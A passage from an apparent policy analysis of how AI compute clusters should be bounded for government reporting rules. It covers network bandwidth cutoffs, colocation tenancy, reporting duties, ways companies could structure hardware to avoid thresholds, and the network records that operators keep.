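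Sources also disagree about the network inside the first Colossus. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) called it the largest single coherent cluster in full operation, leaving aside Google's training across several data centers. Lockwood reports a rumor that the four halls with its first 100,000 GPUs were not designed to run as one system. Both could be right if xAI changed the network as it expanded. Epoch AI estimates that by February 2026 the building had the equivalent of 276,000 H100s, or about 2.7 × 10^20 dense 16-bit operations per second. In May 2026 Anthropic announced an agreement to use all of this capacity. If a fast link connects the building to Colossus II, a rule based only on the network would count the machines that Anthropic uses and those that SpaceX uses for itself as one cluster.

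The table separates what these companies had in operation from what they had only planned or claimed, as of the documents above.

| Cluster | Extent | In operation | Planned or unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 83,000 GB200s | Five buildings at one site | The GPUs and the network that connects them | Expansion to 1 gigawatt |
| Meta, Prometheus | Several buildings | Building-sized networks of about 18,000 GPUs | The complete cluster |
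| Microsoft, Fairwater | One data center per cluster, with links between sites | Atlanta, with a link to Wisconsin | More sites; the bandwidth between sites; hundreds of thousands of GPUs per data center |
| Oracle, Abilene | Several data centers within a two-kilometer radius | First deployment in progress in October 2025 | Clusters of up to 800,000 GPUs |
| SpaceX, Colossus II | Data centers in two cities | Data centers that SpaceX says belong to one cluster | How the sites connect, and whether the first Colossus is included |

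### Building, campus or region?

Treating each building as one cluster works for Microsoft but is often wrong elsewhere. Meta calls its newest networks building blocks for larger clusters, even though bandwidth is full inside each building and falls to between a fifth and a quarter of that on links leaving it. A rule that limited clusters to one building could miss the five-building cluster.

The campus is the boundary that best matches the scale-out network. Meta's five-building cluster and Oracle's design both fit it, and it is physically practical because links of two or three kilometers use common optical parts and need only about a megabyte of buffer each. However, "campus" is an imprecise term. Property lines and addresses have little to do with networks, and Colossus II lies in two cities and two states. Epoch AI's test for its dataset, a continuous campus without significant physical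 separation, might split Colossus II, while Cleanview's usage would add the first Colossus and a power plant to it. A distance limit would be easier to apply. For example, buildings within five kilometers of each other could count as one cluster if a back-end network joins them.

It is harder to decide whether sites in different regions form one cluster. Prometheus may have as much bandwidth between regions as five buildings can send out, and if so, counting only half of Prometheus would make little sense. Other operators may connect their regions with a few cables for backups and software updates. These cases look the same on a map, so for sites farther apart than a campus, the decision has to depend on the cut bandwidth between them. There are few enough of these connections for an operator to report each one.

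The 2023 executive order used the word "datacenter", which would have given the least consistent results because companies use it differently. Microsoft uses it for a site with one enormous cluster, while Oracle says that its cluster connects "multiple data centers", and SpaceX also uses the plural for Colossus II. If the order had followed each company's usage, a Microsoft Fairwater site would have counted as one cluster and Oracle's campus as several, even though the GPUs at each site share a network designed for joint training.

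## Can halls or tenants in one building be separate clusters?

Thousands of accelerators can sit a few meters apart without sharing a network. The owner of two halls may run them as separate systems, and a colocation facility may house competitors unwilling to connect their machines. A definition based on networks should count such groups as separate clusters. But this separation can be easy to change, because cables inside a building are short and cheap, and software can divide or reconnect a network without any change to the cabling.

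### Two halls with one owner

Suppose a company has two halls of 60,000 H100s each in one building, and exceeds the American threshold only if the halls count together. It can separate them physically, by not linking their scale-out networks or by keeping the links switched off, or logically, by using software to stop machines on a shared network from exchanging data.

To join halls that have no link, the company needs unused switch ports, optical transceivers (the parts that turn electrical signals into light) and fiber. About 100 links of 400 Gbit/s are enough for joint training with little delay, and a company that has just wired up 120,000 chips can install 100 more cables without much trouble.

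An unlit link carries no signal, either because the fiber has no transceivers yet or because the transceivers are installed but the operator has disabled the ports.

Logical separation works differently on the two common kinds of network. On Ethernet, an operator defines virtual networks, and the switches pass data only between machines in the same one. On InfiniBand, a program called the subnet manager gives each port a list of keys, and two machines can exchange data only if they have a matching key. Machines with matching keys form a partition.

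The times in this table are rough estimates for a company that has the parts in stock.

| State of the link | What it takes to join the halls | Likely time | Connected at over 300 Gbit/s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link | Ports, transceivers and fiber | Days to weeks | No |
| Fiber without transceivers | Transceivers | Hours to days | Probably not, because bare fiber has no rated speed |
| Complete link with disabled ports | A command | Minutes | Yes by installed hardware, no by current use |
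| Working links, divided by software | New settings | Minutes | Probably yes, because cables and switches connect the machines |

The last column applies the wording of the Commerce proposal, which doesn't address disabled ports or partitions. But the six-month notice period in the Federal Register text covers some future links. A company that intended to light a fiber in August would have had to include it in the notice due on April 15, while a company with no plans to light the same fiber would have had nothing to report.

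Software separation is weak evidence that machines can't work together, as the terms for one group of rented clusters illustrate. SF Compute's *Cluster Requirements* apply to suppliers whose GPU clusters SF Compute rents out to many customers through its marketplace. The scale-out network must have no oversubscription, and the bandwidth between halves of the cluster must reach at least 90% of the theoretical value. Before accepting a cluster, SF Compute tests it as a whole for one to five days, by default with GPUs pooling data as they would in training. It then divides this network among customers with partitions, which it controls itself. So it has already shown that the machines can run a joint job before it separates them. (These clusters are small. SF Compute's *Cluster Technical Requirements*, an earlier version, set a maximum of 2,048 GPUs, which for H100s is 2% of the American threshold.)

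The partitions still matter to customers, because RDMA could otherwise give one customer access to another's GPU memory. SF Compute therefore requires "hard isolation". This protects customers from one another, but whoever runs the subnet manager can still change the partitions. A rule about capacity should therefore count links even if software has divided them or switched them off. It can treat halls with no link, or only bare fiber, as separate clusters if the owner has to report when it joins them.

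The owner also has to separate the front-end networks. SF Compute requires at least 200 Gbit/s of front-end bandwidth for a node of eight H100s and 400 Gbit/s for a node of eight B300s, a newer Blackwell GPU. If one front end serves both halls and each node counts as a machine, halls of H100s are connected under the order's cutoff of 100 Gbit/s but not under Commerce's cutoff of 300 Gbit/s. Halls of B300s are connected under both. A shared management network, at 1 Gbit/s, doesn't connect the halls under any of the definitions.

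### Who controls what in a colocation facility

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which requires data centers to report on their energy use, defines the roles of operators and customers. In a colocation data center, the operator manages and sells space, security, network access, power and cooling, while customers install and manage their own servers, storage and networks. In a "co-hosting" data center, the operator also provides the servers and the network, and customers only run their software on them.

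The table describes a typical colocation arrangement, but contracts vary. "Landlord" means the colocation operator, which may rent the building from someone else.

| Part | Who provides it | What the landlord can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Building, power and cooling | Landlord | How much space and power each tenant uses |
| Racks | Landlord or tenant | Where they stand |
| Servers, accelerators and switches | Tenant | Little about their number or type, except what the power draw suggests |
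| Cables inside a tenant's space | Tenant | Little |
| Cross-connects | Landlord, at a tenant's request | Where each cable starts and ends |

A cross-connect is a cable that the landlord runs between two tenants, or between two spaces of one tenant. The landlord knows where both ends are because it installed the cable, but it may not know the speed. A pair of fibers can carry 10 Gbit/s with one set of transceivers and 400 Gbit/s with another, and the tenants choose the transceivers. The landlord can count cables for a regulator, but it would have to ask the tenants about bandwidth.

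AI companies use such arrangements on a large scale. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents GPUs to AI developers, had 43 data centers in leased buildings at the end of 2025, with over 850 megawatts of active power, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Depending on the lease and the number of tenants, CoreWeave may not control the generators and fuel tanks, and might have to wait for the landlord to restore power after an outage. Bisnow, a property news outlet, named Digital Realty, Chirisa, Lincoln Rackhouse and Flexential among CoreWeave's landlords around the time it went public in 2025.

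In buildings like these, three companies could each call the same cluster theirs. The landlord runs the power and cooling, CoreWeave owns the GPUs and the network, and an AI developer uses them. The European definitions cover only the landlord and CoreWeave, which fits the description of a colocation customer. The AI developer isn't a colocation customer, because it doesn't own the machines, or a co-hosting customer, because the company that provides the servers doesn't run the building.

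### Four tenancy cases

The next table applies three tests to 120,000 H100s in one building. The bandwidth test is Commerce's. The co-location test counts everything in a building, as the draft treaty does. The common-control test counts machines together if one company controls them, which can mean owning them or deciding what they run. The last column applies the duty in the Commerce proposal, which fell on anyone "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster.

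| Case | Bandwidth test | Co-location test | Common-control test | Who would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated tenants with separate networks, 60,000 chips each | Separate | Together | Separate | Nobody |
| One tenant in two suites joined by cross-connects | Together, if a link is fast enough | Together | Together | The tenant |
| Two tenants, 60,000 chips each, both renting to one AI developer | Separate, unless a fast link joins them | Together | Separate by ownership, together by use | Possibly the developer, possibly nobody |
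| One cloud company that divides its network among many customers | Together, if software partitions don't count as gaps | Together | Together by ownership, separate by use | The cloud company |

The co-location test gives the wrong answer for unrelated tenants. A tenant below the threshold could become part of a reportable cluster because another tenant moved in next door, and it might never find out. Under Commerce's wording, nobody would have to report the combined 120,000 chips because nobody possesses all of them, which is a reasonable result.

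The bandwidth test could also count the two tenants as one cluster if both buy 400 Gbit/s connections from the same telecom carrier, because a chain of fast links would then connect them through the carrier's equipment. Whether that chain counts would again depend on how "data center networking" is interpreted. A drafter could settle this by ending the chain wherever traffic enters a carrier's network.

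When one tenant rents several suites, all three tests can give the same result. The tenant clearly has to report if it buys the machines for all the suites at once. Its duty is less clear if it already owns separate groups of machines and orders cross-connects later. As with a company that links two buildings, the duty should apply, but under Commerce's wording it does so only if connecting machines counts as "developing" a cluster. The landlord would also notice the change, since it would have to install the cables.

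The number of cross-connects can indicate how a tenant plans to use them, even if their speeds are unknown. A single cross-connect might be for backups, but an order for several hundred between two rooms of GPUs suggests that the tenant wants to run jobs across both rooms.

Two tenants in one building can have the same customer, because AI developers often use machines that someone else bought for them. Lockwood (2026) lists a $2.6 billion CoreWeave loan for GPUs to serve an OpenAI contract, and another CoreWeave loan for GPUs to serve contracts with two customers. CoreWeave tells investors that its committed contracts run for about five years on average and that customers pay for the agreed capacity whether or not they use it.

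Suppose two such cloud companies are tenants in one building, each owns half the threshold-sized system, and both rent all their GPUs to the same developer. The Commerce text doesn't define "possession". If it means holding the machines, neither cloud company possesses the whole cluster, even if a cross-connect joins the halves. If it includes the exclusive right to use them for five years, the developer possesses the whole cluster.

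The developer might not even need a cross-connect. SF Compute requires internet connections of at least 125 Mbit/s per GPU for clusters of up to 256 nodes, and negotiates the requirement for larger clusters. At the same rate, 60,000 GPUs would have 7.5 Tbit/s, or 75 connections of 100 Gbit/s, none of which would exceed either American cutoff. If the developer could use all of that bandwidth between the two halves, the gradients of a trillion-parameter model would take about two seconds to cross, which would add about 10% to a 20-second training step.

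A regulator would still have learned of a very large training run, because Commerce's separate reporting requirement covered such runs regardless of who owned the hardware. But the regulator might not have received the earlier notice that the computing capacity existed.

A cloud company with 120,000 H100s on one scale-out network has a reportable cluster even if a hundred customers use 1,200 chips each, because it can give all the chips to one customer when its contracts allow. CoreWeave says its infrastructure is fungible between training and running finished models, and that processors in its data centers enforce the separation between tenants. Its contracts make it harder to combine customers' machines than its software does, since it can't simply take back GPUs that a customer has reserved for five years. But contracts expire at different times, and a customer can buy more capacity, so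 the cloud company should report the whole network and state how much of it each large customer has reserved.

If a customer rents more than the threshold amount, the customer and the cloud company could each claim or deny possession, as with the developer in the previous case. Control can be divided further at SF Compute, where a supplier owns the machines, the marketplace runs the partitions and reinstalls the operating system between customers, and the customer decides what the chips calculate.

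The result also depends on where a cloud company's network ends. CoreWeave's 43 data centers averaged about 20 megawatts each. At Meta's ratio of roughly 1.8 kilowatts of building power per GB200, an average building filled with GB200s would have about 11,000 GPUs, or 27% of the American threshold, so it would not count by itself. But CoreWeave's long-distance network connects its data centers, and if all of them were filled with GB200s, together they would have about 12 times the threshold.

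The same network makes it harder to separate one company's cluster from another's. CoreWeave offers customers direct connections of 10, 100 or 400 Gbit/s, and the fastest exceeds both American cutoffs. Some of these customers are large cloud companies that compete with CoreWeave. If the cutoffs are read literally, one 400 Gbit/s connection could make a competitor's data center part of CoreWeave's cluster. A bandwidth test should therefore come with a control test, so that two companies' linked machines count as one cluster only if someone can direct both groups.

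### Should the tenant or the landlord report?

The tenant is the obvious choice to report a cluster, because it knows how many chips it has, what they can do and how it wired them. Commerce's wording also points to the tenant, although the proposal mentions neither tenants nor landlords. BIS wrote in the Federal Register that it wanted information from companies that "have the computing hardware necessary to develop" advanced models, which describes the owner of the machines much better than the landlord. A lawyer could still argue that a landlord who controls the doors and the power has some form of possession.

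The objection is that each tenant sees only its own part, so two tenants who serve the same developer may both be below the threshold without knowing about each other. The Commerce proposal also did not cover some foreign tenants, because it applied only to organizations formed under American law and individuals located in the United States. A company formed abroad, with no American subsidiary, could have put its own machines in an American colocation facility, and neither it nor its landlord would have had to report them.

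A landlord sees the whole building and can't easily move it. For data centers with tenants, the EU requires the operator to report. Every data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment has to report, and on a campus each data center reports separately. Floor area, electricity and water are straightforward to report because the operator has the plans and the meters, but the tenants' equipment is harder. Under the European Commission rules, a colocation operator that can't gather enough data on server and storage capacity may, for the first two reporting periods, estimate how much of the floor its figures cover. It may also extrapolate the capacity of new servers from those that account for at least 90% of the new servers' power demand.

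DIGITALEUROPE (2024), which represents technology companies, had already asked the Commission to clarify which information colocation operators would be able to disclose. To protect confidentiality, the Commission let operators collect tenants' figures through an anonymous internal system. In August 2024, a month before the first reports were due, it had not explained how such a system should work, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024).

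A register of clusters would need to identify the tenants in a building, though a report on the building's energy use would not. Without that information, two rivals with 60,000 chips each would produce the same building total as one company with 120,000.

The EU's network figures would not distinguish them either. Operators report how much bandwidth and data enter and leave the computer room, so the figures don't cover a cable between two tenants inside it. The European Commission's draft *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026), from March 2026, proposed deleting these figures. A revised draft from July would have operators measure the energy use of computing equipment at each rack, as Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) explains. A landlord could use those measurements to see how large each tenant's system is, but not what it connects to. The Commission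 announced its proposed amendments on September 21, 2026, and the European Parliament and the Council have two months to examine them, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026).

Landlords also object that reporting could put them in breach of contract. EUDCA, the association of European data-center operators, complained that a different EU regulation, on risk management and incident reporting, ignored the differences between types of data center and so put colocation operators at risk of violating confidentiality agreements with their clients. A law can deal with the contractual problem by requiring disclosure to the regulator and keeping the reports secret, but this wouldn't help a landlord who doesn't know what is inside a tenant's servers.

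The best arrangement would give tenants and landlords different reporting duties. The tenant would report its chips, their capacity and its network. The landlord would report only what it already knows: the name of each tenant above a certain power level, the rooms it occupies and the number of cross-connects between rooms. A cluster at the American threshold is hard to overlook, because it needs at least 70 megawatts whether it uses H100s or GB200s at Meta's ratio. The power level above which landlords must report a tenant would have to be well below that, perhaps 10 or 20 megawatts, to include tenants who reach the threshold only together. It would also have to fall as chips become more efficient.

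Two duties create duplicate reports. The same 60,000 chips could appear in reports from the landlord, the cloud company and the AI developer, and a regulator who added them up would get three times the real capacity. The regulator can match the reports if each one identifies the building and the rooms. These details also deal with the case of a developer who rents from two tenants, provided that the rule covers anyone who owns or has exclusive use of enough machines.

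Landlords might not need a standing duty. BIS based its proposal on the Defense Production Act, which, as BIS quoted it, lets the President demand records from "any person" and inspect premises when necessary to enforce or administer the act. BIS could probably have used that authority to ask a landlord about a particular tenant whose report looked incomplete. That would be less work for everyone, but BIS would have had to know which landlord to ask.

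## Can a bandwidth cutoff be gamed?

For about 13 months, American export controls on AI chips depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. NVIDIA designed two chips to stay below the limit, and the government then dropped it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which set that limit, later proposed the 300 Gbit/s cutoff for clusters, so this is the closest precedent for how companies might respond to such a cutoff.

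### The limit on chip-to-chip bandwidth

The October 2022 rule required a license to export a chip to China if the chip met two conditions. Its connections to other chips, not counting memory, had to carry at least 600 GB/s in total, counting both directions. It also had to score at least 4,800 on Total Processing Performance, the measure the draft treaty uses. The A100, NVIDIA's main AI chip before the H100, met both, with exactly 600 GB/s. According to Fortune (2023), the rule targeted bandwidth because chips with fast links are especially suited to being networked in data centers.

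NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links. Euronews (2022) reported that a Chinese distributor was listing the A800 at 400 GB/s a month after the rule came out. NVIDIA said that the chip met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed bandwidth, so a software lock would not have been enough.

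The rule covered only chips that met both the performance and bandwidth thresholds, so NVIDIA could avoid it with the H800 by slowing only the links. The H100 scores more than three times the performance threshold, and the H800 is just as fast at the low-precision arithmetic used in AI training.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the bandwidth condition in October 2023. *BIS updated public information page on export controls imposed on advanced computing* (2022, updated later) attributes the change to public comments, recent technology and an analysis of the first rule's effect on national security. In the revised rule, BIS wrote that it had learned that chips outside the old limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

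Since then, chips that score 4,800 or more have required a license, however slow their links are. A lower limit of 1,600 applies to chips with high performance density, which is the score divided by the area of silicon. BIS added this limit so that buyers couldn't replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones. A chip that scores 1,600 needs more than 270 square millimeters of silicon to avoid the stricter of the rule's two tiers.

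In April 2025 the government returned to restricting chips by bandwidth, but more narrowly. It told NVIDIA that the company needed a license to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. The H20 reversed the H800's design. It calculated much more slowly than an H100 but had fast memory and fast links. The notice to NVIDIA left the published thresholds unchanged.

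### Training on the H800

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, on 2,048 H800s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVLink gives each H800 200 GB/s in one direction, of which about 160 GB/s is usable. NVLink gives an H100 450 GB/s. Each GPU's 400 Gbit/s InfiniBand card carries 50 GB/s, the same as with an H100. The scale-up network (NVLink) was therefore only four times as fast as the scale-out network (InfiniBand) on these machines, compared with nine times for the H100.

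DeepSeek's engineers avoided tensor parallelism, which can need more bandwidth between chips than an H800 has. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that careful use of memory made this possible. The engineers instead divided the model into 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts over 64 GPUs in eight nodes.

Expert parallelism then sent a lot of data between nodes, and two design choices kept this manageable. First, the router could send each token only to experts on a limited number of nodes. The token's data crossed InfiniBand once per node, and NVLink distributed it among the GPUs there. Second, the software scheduled these transfers to run during calculations. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes the traffic between experts and between pipeline stages as fully hidden behind computation.

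Hiding the traffic uses some of each GPU's processing units to move data when they could be calculating. The total time lost to the slower links can't be known without the same run on H100s for comparison.

Fast links are harder to do without when a user is waiting for an answer. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a model like theirs could produce at most 67 tokens per second for each user over 400 Gbit/s InfiniBand, and about 1,200 over the NVLink of a 72-GPU GB200 rack, though they call the second figure purely theoretical. This shows that software can't always make up for bandwidth, but it doesn't measure the effect of the export limit, because the comparison is between two kinds of network.

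DeepSeek's run is good evidence that a chip can remain useful for training large models under a bandwidth limit. It is weaker evidence about clusters at the American reporting threshold, because its 2,048 H800s have about 2% of the computing capacity at which that threshold is set. The limit also didn't apply to the scale-out network between nodes. Under Commerce's later proposal, DeepSeek's 400 Gbit/s network cards would have made all the nodes count as one cluster.

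### Why a cluster rule creates different incentives

NVIDIA had a strong reason to redesign its chips. Fortune reports that it expected $400 million in quarterly sales from China, and it could keep much of that business by selling a chip below the limit. By contrast, a company that keeps its cluster below a reporting threshold avoids only reporting and answering the government's questions. BIS estimated in the Federal Register that this work would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year. If 100,000 chips ran 1% slower, their operator would lose the equivalent of almost 9 million chip-hours a year.

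Few operators would slow down a training cluster to avoid that much paperwork. Some might still want to avoid questions about security and safety tests. A law that limited clusters or required customer checks would give operators a stronger motive. But for a reporting rule, the most important weaknesses are those that operators can exploit without losing performance.

A cluster is also harder to define than a chip. A chip has a clear boundary and a bandwidth that the manufacturer fixes before selling it, while every operator's network is different and operators can rewire their clusters after reporting them. NVIDIA could check a chip against a bandwidth limit using one data sheet, but checking a cluster means looking at thousands of switches and cables.

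### Weak points in the wording

Network equipment comes in standard speeds, such as 100, 200, 400 and 800 Gbit/s. If a cutoff equals one of these, the choice between "over" and "or more" can decide whether it covers a whole generation of hardware. The chip rule applied at 600 GB/s "or more", which covered the A100 at exactly 600 GB/s. If BIS had written "more than 600", the A100 would have been exempt without any redesign. The 2023 executive order used "over" 100 Gbit/s, which exempted equipment running at exactly that speed. The simplest remedy is to set the cutoff between two standard speeds, as Commerce proposed.

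An operator could get around a bandwidth cutoff by setting a faster port to run below it. In calculations by Bonato and colleagues, the effect of slower links ranged from almost no slowdown to a doubling of the time per training step. The chip rule avoided arguments about settings by using the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. For clusters, this approach would also count operators who run their network cards slowly for ordinary reasons, such as older switches. And a manufacturer can always offer a slower model, as NVIDIA did.

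An operator can also use many slow links in place of one fast link. This may have no drawback, as with the eight-port network cards that Araujo and colleagues describe. A cutoff on total bandwidth prevents this. The chip rule had to use total bandwidth because a limit of 600 GB/s per link would have missed a Blackwell GPU, for example, whose NVLink bandwidth is the sum of 18 links of 100 GB/s each.

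A cluster rule could similarly add up the bandwidth of all the network ports that serve one accelerator, so that it wouldn't matter how engineers divide bandwidth among the ports. But the total shows only how much data a chip can send, not where it can send it, so a single fast cable between two halls could still make them count as one cluster. Measuring the cut bandwidth, which is the total across all links between the halls, avoids that problem, but someone then has to choose where to make the cut.

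Dividing ownership of a cluster does not reduce its performance. Suppose two subsidiaries of one company each own a hall of 60,000 H100s, and fast links join the halls. Together the machines meet Commerce's definition of a cluster, but neither subsidiary possesses all of it. The proposal has no clause on affiliates. BIS could argue that the subsidiaries count as one company, because the proposal's definition of "company" includes "any other organized group of persons", but it could hardly rely on that argument.

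A common-control clause could be modeled on the revised chip rule. After reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based the controls on where a buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. A cluster rule could count connected machines together if their owners have the same ultimate parent. Joint ventures and minority stakes would still cause disputes, and even for the chip rule, BIS had to ask the public how to define a company's headquarters. The clause would also miss an AI developer that rents from two unrelated cloud companies, unless it covered exclusive use as well, which would require examining many more contracts.

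### Connecting the machines later

A company can report accurately and connect its machines afterward. Commenters raised a similar problem with the export controls on supercomputers. One warned that the operator of a Chinese computer below the threshold could quietly upgrade it with parts from other suppliers, so a statement from the buyer would soon be out of date. BIS replied that it would keep adding organizations to its restricted list, and that it expected sellers to assess the information they receive in the normal course of business, but not to obtain statements from every computer user in China.

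A cluster rule has an advantage because it puts the duty on the operator, who knows what it has connected. But quarterly reports leave a gap. Under Commerce's proposal, a company that filed on April 15 and decided the next day to join two halls would not have had to file again until July 15. In those 90 days, a cluster just large enough to require a report, running at 40% of its full speed, could perform 3.1 × 10^26 operations, three times the proposal's threshold for reporting a training run. A company that had never exceeded a threshold would have had no earlier report on file.

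One remedy is to count machines "capable of being connected", much as the chip rule counted chips "programmable to have" the listed bandwidth. A chip's physical design limits what software can enable, but the owner of two data halls can always buy more cable to connect them. The clause would therefore have to be limited to equipment already installed, and even then it could cover spare ports kept for repairs. A duty to notify the government before connecting large groups of machines would be more precise, but operators would have to tell a regulator about engineering changes they now make without asking anyone.

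### A clause against avoidance

A general anti-avoidance clause would let the regulator disregard any arrangement whose main purpose is to keep a cluster below the threshold. It could cover the subsidiaries, the slower port settings and combinations the drafters didn't anticipate.

An investigator would struggle to prove that a company designed its network to avoid the cutoff. OpenAI and Microsoft split their network cards into slow ports to reduce cost and improve reliability. DeepSeek built its scale-out network as several parallel networks with two layers of switches, which Zhao and colleagues say cost less than the usual three layers. Someone looking only at the wiring might suspect avoidance in both cases.

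The clause would also make the rule less predictable. NVIDIA could design the A800 with confidence because the test was numerical. If the export rule had forbidden designs meant to avoid it, BIS might have blocked the A800 much sooner, but other manufacturers would have had to guess which of their slower chips were acceptable. One commenter had already complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculations. Advance rulings would reduce the uncertainty. BIS already gives advisory opinions to exporters who aren't sure how its rules apply, and the operator of a planned cluster could ask for one before ordering the switches.

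### When ordinary networks catch up

A fixed cutoff can also fail when nobody is trying to avoid it. As networks get faster, a speed that once identified special equipment becomes normal, and the rule starts to cover networks unrelated to joint training. Gaming causes the opposite error, because it leaves out clusters that the rule should cover.

| Network | Speed | Over 100 Gbit/s? | Over 300 Gbit/s? |
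|---|---|---|---|
| Usual upper limit in conventional data centers when Google built its fourth-generation AI chips | 100 Gbit/s | No | No |
| Meta's front end, per GB200 | 200 Gbit/s | Yes | No |
| SF Compute's minimum front end, per node of eight B300s | 400 Gbit/s | Yes | Yes |
| Scale-out card for one H200 | 400 Gbit/s | Yes | Yes |
| Meta's back end, per GB200 | 800 Gbit/s | Yes | Yes |
| NVIDIA's scale-out network for Rubin, per GPU | 1,600 Gbit/s | Yes | Yes |

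The order's cutoff already covers Meta's front end, and if that network's speed doubled once more, it would exceed Commerce's cutoff too. At such speeds, front-end links could join a cloud company's whole fleet into one cluster. The company would probably still report, but the government would learn little from its report about the largest model the company could train.

The obvious remedy is to revise the cutoff periodically. In the Federal Register, BIS wrote that it expected to update its technical conditions as technology advanced, and its proposal tripled the order's cutoff less than a year after the order. But revision can be slow. BIS took a year to remove the bandwidth limit for chips, even though the A800 was on sale within weeks of the rule. Raising a cluster cutoff can also exclude older systems that are as capable as ever. If the cutoff rose from 300 to 600 Gbit/s, a cluster of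 120,000 H100s with one 400 Gbit/s card per GPU would count as separate machines, even though its hardware had not changed. The revised rule would need to keep the old cutoff for older hardware.

A cutoff could also rise automatically if it were set as a percentage of a chip's scale-up bandwidth, such as 5%. This would work well at Meta, where the back end has 11% of NVLink's speed and the front end has about 3%. But the scale-out network for Google's TPU 8t has only 2% of the chip's scale-up bandwidth, or 4% if Google's figure adds both directions together, so the rule would leave out a network that Google built for training. A regulator could set a different percentage for each design, but would still have to revise the rule with every new generation of chips.

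### Training that rarely synchronizes

Better wording can't solve every problem, because the bandwidth a shared job needs depends on the training method. In low-communication training, each copy of the model takes many steps by itself instead of pooling gradients with the others after every step. The copies then exchange their parameter changes, combine them and continue from the same point.

Take the two halls again, with a trillion-parameter model and 20-second steps. Each exchange still involves 2 TB, or 16 terabits. If exchanges may add 5% to the training time, the halls need a combined bandwidth of

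16 Tbit ÷ (0.05 × 20 seconds × *k*) = 16 Tbit/s ÷ *k*,

where *k* is the number of steps between exchanges.

| Steps between exchanges | Time between exchanges | Total bandwidth between the halls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 seconds | 16 Tbit/s |
| 10 | 3.3 minutes | 1.6 Tbit/s |
| 100 | 33 minutes | 160 Gbit/s |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 16 Gbit/s |

If the halls exchanged data only every 100 steps, all the traffic between them would fit on one link below Commerce's cutoff. With 1,000 steps between exchanges, it would fit below the draft treaty's 25 Gbit/s. These figures assume that the chips wait during each exchange and that the link runs at full speed.

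The drawback is that the copies drift apart between exchanges, and combining them can undo some of what each has learned, so the operator may need more steps to reach the same quality. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model this way on a trillion tokens, with machines on three continents. It reported that the chips spent over 80% of their time calculating. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the run took 6 × 10^22 operations, or about 1/1,700 of the American threshold for training runs. The run shows that the method works across great distances, but it is weak evidence of how much quality would be lost in a run a thousand times larger. An operator determined to stay below a cutoff might accept a considerable loss. If training took 20% more operations, the operator could compensate by using 20% more chips.

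In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, and that states would have a reason to train this way if an agreement banned large runs. They therefore consider tracking chips more reliable than looking for data centers. They also suggest physically limiting the bandwidth out of a group of, for example, 128 chips, so that it is enough for text but not for gradients.

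No practical bandwidth cutoff can cover training that synchronizes every few hours, because a cutoff that low would also cover ordinary internet connections and place almost every accelerator in the world in one cluster. The Commerce Department's separate threshold for training runs avoids this problem, but the regulator then depends on the developer to say that machines at several sites are training the same model.

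## What can operators document, and what can outsiders check?

A company can't run 100,000 accelerators without detailed records of how it wired them, so the operator of a reportable cluster already holds most of the evidence about where that cluster ends. A regulator has almost none of this evidence at first and has to decide how much to trust what the operator provides.

### Records that operators already keep

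Engineers keep these records to build and repair the network.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Design drawings | The network that the operator meant to build | Whether the installers followed the drawings |
| Cable and port map | Which two ports each cable joins, and in which rooms | Changes that nobody entered |
| Purchase records for switches and optical parts | The most links of each speed that the operator could have installed | Where the parts are |
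| Automatic neighbor discovery | Which two ports a working link joins | Disabled links, and anything beyond the next device |
| InfiniBand subnet-manager map | The working switches, ports and links in one InfiniBand network | Other networks that join the same machines |
| Topology file for a job scheduler | Which nodes are under which switches | Machines that the scheduler doesn't manage |
| Traffic counters | How much data passed through each port | How much more the link could carry |

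In neighbor discovery, each device regularly sends its name and port number over its links, and the device at the other end stores them. Software can collect these entries from every switch and assemble a map. An InfiniBand subnet manager already builds such a map, because it has to find every port before it can work out routes. However, the map covers only that manager's network. In a rail-only system, eight subnet managers could each report a separate network, and someone would have to notice that the same nodes appear in all eight.

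A job scheduler, the program that assigns machines to jobs, uses its topology file to place each job on machines that are close together. The file is good evidence of which machines the operator intends to use together, although an administrator may have written it by hand and simplified it.

Purchase records can expose a large discrepancy but not a small one. A hall with 60,000 chips, one port per chip and three layers of switches without oversubscription has 180,000 links, which need 360,000 transceivers if they are all optical. If the operator buys 1% extra as spares, the 3,600 spares are enough for 1,800 more links. Two such halls need only about 100 links between them to train together with little delay, so the operator could build those links from spares without changing its purchases.

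The largest operators combine many of these records in a database. *Experiences with Modeling Network Topologies at Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Mogul, Goricanec and colleagues, 2020) describes Google's version, MALT, which over 100 of the company's teams were using at the time. It covers everything from cities, buildings and rooms down to racks, switches, ports and links. The entry for a link can include its maximum capacity and its state, such as planned, operational or faulty. Links in MALT run in one direction, so an ordinary cable usually appears as a pair of links, which suits calculating cut bandwidth.

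Google also keeps versions of the network for different dates. In one example, engineers who want to double the capacity between London and Paris start with a model of the network as they expect it to be in six months. The Commerce proposal also asked companies to report six months ahead. Google checks new cable connections both automatically and by hand rather than assuming that the database is right. If a cable is in the wrong port but does no harm, the engineers may leave it there and correct the model.

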